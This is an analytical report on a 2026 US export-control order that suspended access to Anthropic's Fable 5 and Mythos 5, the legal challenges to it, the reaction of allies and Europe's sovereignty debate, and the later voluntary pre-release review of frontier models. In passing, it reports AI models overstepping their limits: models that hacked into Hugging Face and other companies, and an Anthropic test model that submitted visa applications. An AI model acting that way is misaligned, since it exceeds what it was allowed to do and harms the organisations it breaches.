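The government might have done better with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the Treasury uses for sanctions. The Act covers many transactions with foreigners, not only exports, and Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. But the Treasury has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter. IEEPA's Berman Amendment also bars the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials". Anthropic's customers could argue that a model's answers are informational materials, like the contents of a book or a news service.

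Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of the EAR in general but not of § 4817, the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited. The Secretary may not use § 4817 to control any technology described in the section of IEEPA that contains the exemptions. By relying on § 4817, Lutnick brought the argument about informational materials into a dispute over export controls. It is uncertain how a court would apply the exemption to a program that writes its answers on request.

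### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, raised these arguments in court. It sued the government in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform". It argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. In its complaint, it also disputed that using a model in the cloud is a release, and claimed that the exemption for informational materials applied. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* quotes its claim that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations.

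Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick lifted the licence requirement a week after the suit began. The press reports of the case date from its first days. They record no ruling and do not show whether Legion continued the suit.

Legion would have had to overcome two objections before a judge considered the meaning of "export". The order did not forbid Anthropic to serve American companies, so the government could say that Legion lost Fable 5 because of Anthropic's choice. Legion would answer that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order, because Anthropic had no other way to comply in the time it had. That answer is strong for the first days but weaker for the later period, when Anthropic might have readmitted business customers whose staff it could check.

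The other objection is that the case lost its purpose when the order ended. Courts generally do not decide whether an expired order was lawful, but they make exceptions when an agency could easily repeat the action or when such orders tend to end before a judge can rule. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if "circumstances change", which helps Legion on this point.

### How much a court can review, and how soon

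Companies that object to a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act gives them a right to go to court, and it lets judges postpone a decision while they review it and set it aside if it is arbitrary. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code removes all of this for functions that officials exercise under ECRA, because it excludes sections 701 to 706 of title 5, the Act's whole chapter on judicial review.

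Section 4821 does not mention claims that an official has violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers granted by the statute. American courts are reluctant to treat silence as a bar to such claims, so a free speech claim like those in the encryption cases could probably go ahead, as could Legion's claim that the order exceeded ECRA. But without the Administrative Procedure Act, a company arguing that an official exceeded a statute usually has to show a plain breach of a clear limit, rather than rely on a debatable interpretation.

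Of the objections to the June order, the missing identification under § 4817 is the best suited to such a claim, because a judge can check whether the departments made one and need not decide how dangerous Fable 5 was. The argument that access is not a release is stronger on its merits, but it rests largely on BIS's regulations and opinions, so a judge might think that BIS had misread them and still not find a plain breach of the statute. Anthropic's main complaint, that the bypass was minor and the order an overreaction, is the sort of claim that § 4821 bars.

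A company can still ask for an emergency injunction, and a judge can grant one within days. The company has to show that it will probably win and that the harm is too urgent to wait for a full ruling. Judges hesitate to overrule officials on national security, especially when some of the evidence is secret. Users are in a worse position than the developer because they have to learn of a private letter, hire lawyers and establish their right to sue while the model is off. Legion took 11 of the order's 18 days to file its complaint.

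ECRA preserves a right to a hearing when Commerce imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic could have kept both models running, waited for the penalty and then argued that it had exported nothing. If it had lost, it would have faced fines, and the executives who made the decision would have risked prison.

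## What the shutdown did to users and allies, and how they responded

Legion LegalTech, an American company, lost a model because of a rule about foreigners. Foreign customers and their governments had worried about such a cut-off for more than a year, largely because of what happened to one man's email account.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court's judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Khan had lost his email. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton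 Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft's Danish office told the press, "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." But in the same statement Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". The two accounts differ less than the argument about them suggested, since in both of them Khan lost his account and the court as a whole kept its email.

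In *When Governments Pull the Plug*, Christakis (2025) discusses the case alongside several others. In October 2019 Adobe announced that it would cut off its customers in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order. It restored service within weeks, after getting a licence. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and office software of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company 49 per cent owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services just before a hearing.

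In both cases, as in June 2026, a provider facing a broad legal duty and heavy penalties suspended service first and worked out the details later. But Christakis thought such suspensions were rare and narrow. Each affected one person, one company or one country, whereas the June order affected users everywhere.

American cloud companies spent much of 2025 trying to calm their European customers. Microsoft promised in April to keep its European services running through any political or trade dispute, and Amazon designed a European cloud that could keep working if disconnected from the rest of the world. British MPs were still uneasy in February 2026, when they questioned Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Milward saw very little argument for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology, and the committee's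 chair, Liam Byrne, replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland.

Many Europeans shared Byrne's doubts. In a January survey of 5,079 people in all 27 EU countries, 86 per cent said that a sudden American move to restrict Europe's digital services "should not be ruled out", and 59 per cent called it a real and concrete risk already (Kaye, *Europe launches 'anti-kill switch' cloud shield as Trump fears grip Brussels*). The second figure is stronger evidence of concern, because the first statement is easy to agree with. Executives seem to have been less worried. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, said after the June order that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that Washington could simply cut off access (Birchall, 2026, *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*).

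### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists already called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". In their paper of that title, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where others already have. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages banks use to arrange international transfers. American officials used SWIFT to trace terrorist finance, and in 2018 the company suspended some Iranian banks under pressure from Washington.

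The theory requires a state to have both a hub and domestic laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could use the internet to gather information but lacked the institutions to make its internet companies cut other countries off. If the June order was lawful, export licensing now fills that gap for hosted AI models. The panopticon effect is also available, because a provider receives every question its customers ask. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

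Farrell and Newman also predict that states that fear a cut-off will start to look for ways around the hub, so a state that uses this power often may end up losing it. They think the United States has most to fear from its allies in this respect, because European countries control important parts of global networks themselves and could credibly build alternatives. They say the power hardly exists in the oil market, because buyers can turn to so many sellers. Much of the response to the June order has been an attempt to give users of AI models a similar choice of suppliers.

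### What users lost

The largest figures about the shutdown exaggerate its effects. Anthropic mentioned hundreds of millions of people, and Birchall puts the company's business customers at more than 300,000. Most of those businesses had been using older Claude models, which stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for about three and a half days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and companies that had tried it could usually go back to what they had used before.

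Some politicians described much more serious effects. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, claimed hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly been stripped of access to Fable 5. Any that were using it did lose access, but Carns named none and didn't say what work had stopped. Legion's complaint about its own platform was more specific. A small software company that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5 in launch week would have had good reason to complain.

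Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software probably lost more, though there were fewer than 200 of them. They had fewer substitutes, and those that had used the earlier Mythos model had had time to organise their work around such a tool.

Security specialists who objected to the order drafted an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross over the weekend and published it on Monday 15 June on a website called "Free Fable". Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported just over 30 signatories, including people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom and academics from Johns Hopkins. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reported more than 50, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* more than 100, presumably because people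 kept signing. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, explained the central argument in a separate statement, writing that defenders have to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them and need the most capable models to do it.

Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the letter's signers also argued, as Anthropic did, that the order was pointless because GPT-5.5 and other models had the same capability. Alex Stamos, who had read Amazon's research, told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for every security bug. He said only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully automatic attack.

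These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, security teams could have used it for the 18 days and lost little. Fable 5's safeguards were also so strict about security work that, according to the letter, the profession joked about them on launch day. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other" and noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos 5 even after the order ended. Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

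The letter is more persuasive if each argument applies to a different model. Withdrawing Fable 5 made little difference to attackers or defenders, but withdrawing Mythos 5 took a valuable tool from a small group of defenders whom Anthropic had already vetted. The restriction on Mythos 5 is therefore harder to justify on security grounds, unless officials had good reason for their suspicions about who was using it.

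Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a ban bars most engineers at American laboratories from using their own laboratories' best models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents and so are not foreign persons. Still, losing even a fifth of the engineers working on its newest model would noticeably affect a laboratory.

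### Eighteen days as downtime

Companies that buy online services usually measure reliability as availability, the share of time for which a service works. A common promise is 99.9 per cent. A year has 8,760 hours, so the provider may be offline for

0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours

The June shutdown lasted about 18 days, or 432 hours, so a model that worked perfectly for the rest of the year would be available about 95.1 per cent of the time. The shutdown used up 49 years' worth of the downtime that the promise allows. If Washington did the same thing once every ten years, downtime would average 43 hours a year, about five times what the promise allows.

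The sum counts every hour without Fable 5 as a total loss, although Anthropic's older models still worked. A fairer measure multiplies the 432 hours by the share of the model's usefulness that the customer lost. A customer who found an older model 90 per cent as useful lost the equivalent of 43 hours. The older model would have had to be about 98 per cent as useful to keep the loss within the 8.76 hours, which is plausible for summarising documents or drafting emails. A Mythos 5 partner whose work no other model could do lost close to the full 432 hours.

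The 432 hours also do not reflect how hard the shutdown was to plan for. Engineers prepare for ordinary failures by keeping a second copy of a service somewhere else, and Fable 5's customers could choose among several cloud companies. The order cut off access through all of them at once, because it applied to the model, whichever company's servers it ran on. The only useful backup was another developer's model or an older one from Anthropic. Customers also did not know in June that the shutdown would last 18 days, so they could not tell whether to wait for Fable 5 to return or start rebuilding their systems without it.

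### Allies under the same rule as adversaries

Unlike the 2025 rule, the order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Even the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5, now needed a licence to use it. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel and India got no exemption for belonging to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to keep its members' AI supply chains out of China's reach.

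The risk of diversion gave officials a reason for a uniform rule, since exempting Germany would have shown foreign intelligence officers where to pose as customers. This reason is much weaker for Mythos 5, and it doesn't explain why American organisations were allowed to use that model again before vetted partners abroad were. But the administration may simply have been in a hurry, and Lutnick's staff could not have negotiated exemptions with every allied government on a Friday afternoon.

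The European Commission responded mildly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the problem a shared challenge. National politicians used stronger language. Nolan quotes two candidates for high office in France. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and Bruno Retailleau, who is running for president in 2027, said that a dependent nation can be unplugged overnight.

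Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that Washington may have had legitimate security reasons to act, but that the way it acted put its influence at risk. He expects unilateral control to increase American leverage for a while and then encourage allies to reduce their dependence. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts the same. Whether allies do so depends on whether they can find a better alternative.

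### What European institutions proposed

The Commission had already published a plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. It covers chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of its two main bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission puts the total investment at €422 billion over ten years, but has not confirmed where the money will come from.

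Critics thought the package was too weak even before the June order. Nolan reports that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts under the proposed rules would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and that any supplier could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe defends its limited scope. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, he points out that the bill directly affects only what public bodies buy, so private companies have little to fear from it.

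The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, states that more data centres would not have kept Fable 5 running in Europe. Hosting data and computing in France might give the French government some leverage in negotiations, but it would not prevent the shutdown of an American service, because the company providing it must still obey American law. The council also warns that if American companies rent most of the new capacity, Europe will have paid for buildings without gaining control.

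The council does not expect Washington to cut off ordinary office software or cloud storage on a large scale or for long. It considers frontier models more exposed, because the American government has begun to treat them as strategic assets. It therefore wants Europe to develop its own frontier models, using part of the publicly funded supercomputers in France and Germany. It also wants public bodies to prefer European suppliers, and rules that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. It suggests that European laboratories could try to recruit foreign engineers in the United States who are affected by the order, but admits that France offers few jobs in frontier AI outside Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer, and AMI Labs.

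Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU spread the cost by pooling its computing power with "middle powers", naming Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. A consortium could afford a larger training run than any of its members could alone, and no single foreign government could stop it. The members would then have to share authority over the resulting model, agreeing on who could use it and who could withdraw it.

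### Build models or secure access?

European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own, because the American government can shut off American ones at any time, sometimes without explaining why. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built up together to compete with Boeing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that Europe would need several such companies rather than one, because nobody can count on commercial developers to keep publishing their weights.

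Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks this would waste money. He says Europe won't be able to develop models that compete with Mythos or Fable 5, and should secure access to the American ones instead. He proposes doing this through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats of trade measures. American developers need sites and electricity, so Europe could offer these in exchange for guaranteed service.

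The cost of building is easier to estimate. The Commission's €422 billion is about $490 billion, or $49 billion a year, and it has to cover chips and cloud computing as well as AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the 2026 AI spending of the largest American data centre companies at roughly $725 billion, nearly 15 times that annual figure. The comparison is rough, because the American companies serve the whole world, but a gap of that size supports Röttger's pessimism. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral has fallen far behind in the past two years, and that Europe also lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them. Germany's electricity generation has dropped to its 1985 level.

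Securing access costs much less money, but a private contract offers limited protection because it does not override a government's order. Anthropic could promise a European ministry uninterrupted service and still have to stop if Commerce sent a letter. The ministry might at best get compensation. Milward told MPs that Microsoft had committed itself to defending government customers in American courts. That would help in a long dispute, but the June order ended before any reported ruling in Legion's case. Only a promise from the American government would address the problem, which is why Röttger needs the trade threats. A government that makes such threats has to be ready to carry them out, and the EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its digital technology, so it would be threatening companies that its own hospitals and banks use every day.

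Christakis, writing nine months before the order, argues more generally against self-sufficiency. If every country built its own complete set of technology, each would pay the same fixed costs again. Countries would still depend on one another for software updates and warnings about new attacks, and might be less secure if they received them more slowly. Sandra Wachter, who teaches technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that matching the American models is a sensible aim, and asks whether an all-out race is worth the cost if the gap is only a few percentage points. She would rather see Europe develop smaller models that need less computing power, and build alliances with like-minded countries.

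Wachter's suggestion makes sense because a fallback can be useful without equalling the best American model. If a European model were 90 per cent as good for a hospital's purposes, the hospital could use the American one on ordinary days, switch during a shutdown, and lose only a tenth of the value while the shutdown lasted. Such a model would also make Röttger's bargaining easier, since a buyer who can go elsewhere gets better terms. A modest building programme and a serious effort to negotiate would therefore support each other. Neither would help much with tasks that only the very best model can do, and Geiping expects the damage there to grow as more of the economy comes to need strong AI.

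### Rivals' advertising and customers' choices

Competitors saw the order as a chance to sell. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own open model, built on one from China's Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese AI laboratory, promised that its Fugu Ultra would provide "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

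Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the three releases as responses to American policy. This is convincing for the advertising but not for the models themselves, because training a model takes months and Z.ai must have nearly finished GLM-5.2 before Lutnick signed his letter. At most, the order affected when the developers released their models and how they described them. Their advertising is not evidence of the models' quality or of how well open-weight models can replace the closed ones.

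The clearest sign that customers are turning to Chinese models also predates the order. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, the Chinese open-weight share grew from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's users are not typical customers, because they have already decided to shop around, and low prices would explain much of the growth. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick that he was worried about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). Those companies had less reason than foreign ones to fear export controls.

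Large European companies mostly stayed with their suppliers in the first weeks. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, told Raconteur that most were putting quick adoption and performance ahead of sovereignty. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". In a survey by CUDO Compute, which sells cloud computing, 46 per cent of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, but 43 per cent said cost and performance mattered more than sovereignty.

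Companies that stayed were not necessarily complacent. A company that moves to a weaker model loses something every day, whereas one that stays loses only if there is another shutdown. If a European model were 5 per cent less useful all year round, a company that switched to it would lose the equivalent of about 18 days of use a year, as much as if the June shutdown happened every year and it had no fallback. Most companies would have lost more by switching completely than by staying, unless they expected shutdowns much longer or more frequent than the one in June.

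Many companies spread their work among several suppliers instead. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen along with American and European ones. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others. A letter about one American model would leave such a company with plenty of alternatives, but the company has to test each one on its own work and keep its software compatible with all of them. Warner, who thinks of sovereignty as a matter of degree, similarly advises companies to control the few parts of their technology that matter most.

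Some buyers have stronger reasons to leave. Meyers says companies with valuable trade secrets take sovereignty more seriously, and suggests that this was a major consideration when ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, bought a stake in Mistral. Regulators in finance and energy also worry when the companies they supervise all rely on a few suppliers from one country. Arno Schäfer, whose Finnish company UpCloud competes with the American cloud providers, told Birchall that customers now treat sovereignty as a question of keeping their business running. He has an interest in saying so, and customers' talk about sovereignty doesn't show that they are changing what they buy.

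These interviews and surveys are poor evidence of what buyers did later, because large organisations change suppliers slowly even after deciding to. The ICC had a stronger motive than any company, because its prosecutor had already been disconnected and the whole court was under threat of sanctions. It confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, the court was still working with Microsoft early the next year, and the prosecutor's office was storing and analysing its evidence with other American products. A company that decided in June 2026 to leave its American AI supplier could easily still be a customer at the end of the year.

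## Voluntary review backed by the threat of a licence, June to December 2026

American developers had to decide how much influence to give the government over their next releases. On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for the government to test the strongest models before release.

### What the executive order set up

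According to The Next Web, a much tougher earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release, and Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he thought the draft "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The government was already testing some models by agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May.

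Under the signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. This is meant to let organisations that run power grids or banks find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers get the same tool.

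The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows the partner phase, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

Trump's promise not to create a licence covers only section 3 of the executive order, which states that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and BIS already had the power to send is-informed letters. The June order therefore went against the spirit of the executive order without breaching its text. Anthropic could not have sued over the promise, because the executive order gives companies no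 rights that a court can enforce.

The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had shown the government Fable 5 before releasing it on 9 June, when the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the framework. Other developers could see that if a company kept a model on sale against officials' wishes, it might lose the model within hours, even if it had cooperated earlier.

### OpenAI's staggered release

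OpenAI was the next to launch a model of this kind. On Wednesday 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. Quartz (2026) reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier.

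The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman had told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback.

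The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then ran more tests, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies.

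This was legally correct, at least for domestic releases. But whether OpenAI had a free choice depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which nobody outside the government knows. Some evidence suggests it didn't need a threat. It had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, and Anthropic had given its first Mythos model only to selected partners in April. On the other hand, OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at once. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* records that Altman began with the words "Bad news" when he publicly announced the change.

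OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", but accepted it as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Launching as planned would have been quicker if refusing had no consequences, so this explanation suggests that OpenAI expected some, though perhaps only a quarrel with officials whose goodwill it needed.

The staggered release did less damage than the June order because nobody lost a model they were already using. But it also kept the model from Americans. Export law at least gives officials a reason to treat Americans and foreigners differently, whereas an informal request can cover any customer they choose.

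### From a request to a threat

Officials themselves soon linked the voluntary scheme to export controls. At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that developers who did not follow the process in the executive order now knew that his agency could restrict their models with the "tools at our disposal", S&P Global reports.

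Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in an October interview with The Information. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed, when asked, that export controls were an appropriate way to do this. He cited the old limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. He also said that Anthropic had come under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. By Anthropic's account, more than four hours passed between the first request to take the models down and the letter. Still, Michael clearly wanted other developers to remember how quickly the government had acted.

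A simple calculation shows why such a reminder might be enough. Suppose that each day's delay before launch costs a developer one unit of money. A day offline after launch costs five, because customers have already built the model into their products and some of them will leave for good. A full review takes 30 days, and an order would last 18 days, as it did in June. The review then costs 30 units and the order costs 5 × 18 = 90. If *p* is the chance that a developer who declines the review will receive an order, and the review removes that chance, accepting the review pays when

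30 < 90 × *p*

or in other words when *p* is more than one in three. Officials can then obtain a month's delay without sending a letter. Counting the letters BIS has sent would therefore understate its influence.

The result depends on the assumed costs, but the same calculation can be applied to GPT-5.6, which reached the public 13 days late. Under the same assumptions, that delay was worth accepting if OpenAI put the chance of an order above 13/90, or about one in seven. A developer also has to guess how long an order would last, since Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no end date. If the developer expected 60 days offline, an order would cost 300 units, and any chance above one in ten would justify the full 30-day review.

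Anthropic's experience makes a review less attractive. The executive order does not promise that the government will leave a model alone once it has passed. If a reviewed model still had a one-in-ten chance of being switched off, a developer would benefit from accepting review only if *p* were above about 43 per cent. A government that wants developers to volunteer therefore has a reason to protect those who do.

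A developer can also weaken the threat by learning who its users are. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If a developer could keep its American customers during an order, and they brought in half its sales, an 18-day order would cost 45 units instead of 90. The 30-day review would then be worth its cost only if the chance of an order were above two in three.

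### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, six AI companies signed a further accord with Trump. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy but did not specify its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and Michael is a vice chair.

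The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, but that new laws or rules did not come up at the first meeting.

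For now, the task force has expectations of developers but no known power of its own to stop a release. If a company ignored it, officials would have to use an existing power such as export control, which belongs to Commerce. Michael's interview therefore matters more than an official's opinion usually would, because he was describing how the government might enforce his own task force's requests.

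Export controls are poorly suited to some of these requests. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A licence requirement for foreign users would not restrain a model that its developer is still testing. Officials could threaten to restrict one of the company's released models as punishment for reporting such an incident late, but they would then have to explain to a court how that model's foreign users were connected to the incident.

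The task force might eventually produce clearer standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a plan under which Clayton may let the industry set up a body to write its own safety and security standards. Developers could plan around these standards if the government agreed to follow them when deciding whether to restrict a model.

### Speed, flexibility and a secret standard

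The first argument for the arrangement is that it is fast. GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, whereas under the mandatory 90-day review in the abandoned draft, a model submitted on 26 June could have waited until 24 September. Developers whose models are far from the frontier don't have to file anything, and officials can raise or lower the threshold as models improve. Officials can also test what a model does, instead of counting the operations used to train it as BIS did in 2025. When Representative Keith Self pressed Kessler on the agency's policies, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

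Defenders can also point to what happened in July. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Congress would have needed months to write a law in response, but officials already in regular contact with the developers could at least ask questions the same day.

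The main complaint is that companies can't know the standard. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified tests with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. The agencies were due to finish the framework by 1 August. On 4 August the White House went over a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called this "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

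Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump administration, made much the same point in Fortune in June, describing an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries about what a president could do with an unpublished process. In its hypothetical example, officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The think tank offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would find it hard to tell because the process is unpublished.

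The complaint applies less to the largest developers, because they saw the draft framework and the executive order allows the government to share its test results with them. A start-up that was not at the meeting, or a hospital deciding whether to rely on a model, has much less information. But even the companies at the meeting had no published criteria to cite if officials treated them unfairly.

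Officials treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic, but an outsider can't tell why without knowing the threshold or the results. They may have done so because OpenAI's model was less dangerous, because OpenAI agreed to wait, or because they had no earlier quarrel with it. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome in its tests but did not produce a working one. Roytburg and Nolan write that Sol appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5.

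Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn which flaws the agency considers important. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so the White House could publish who decides, how long they have, how a company can object and whether passing gives any protection from a later order. Developers still wouldn't know whether their model would pass, but they could judge much better whether to volunteer it.

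Meanwhile, lawyers have been advising companies based on what happened to Anthropic. HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary scheme, and suggests that cooperating may bring faster and better results than going to court. This is sensible advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, no court will rule on whether the threat has a legal basis.

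### The November rule on chips

In November, BIS issued a detailed public rule about computing power. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to remote access to advanced chips and servers, although the title could easily suggest a control on using models. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

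Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. The new rule, in force since 19 November, applies to exports of advanced chips anywhere in the world. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS adds up across a data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

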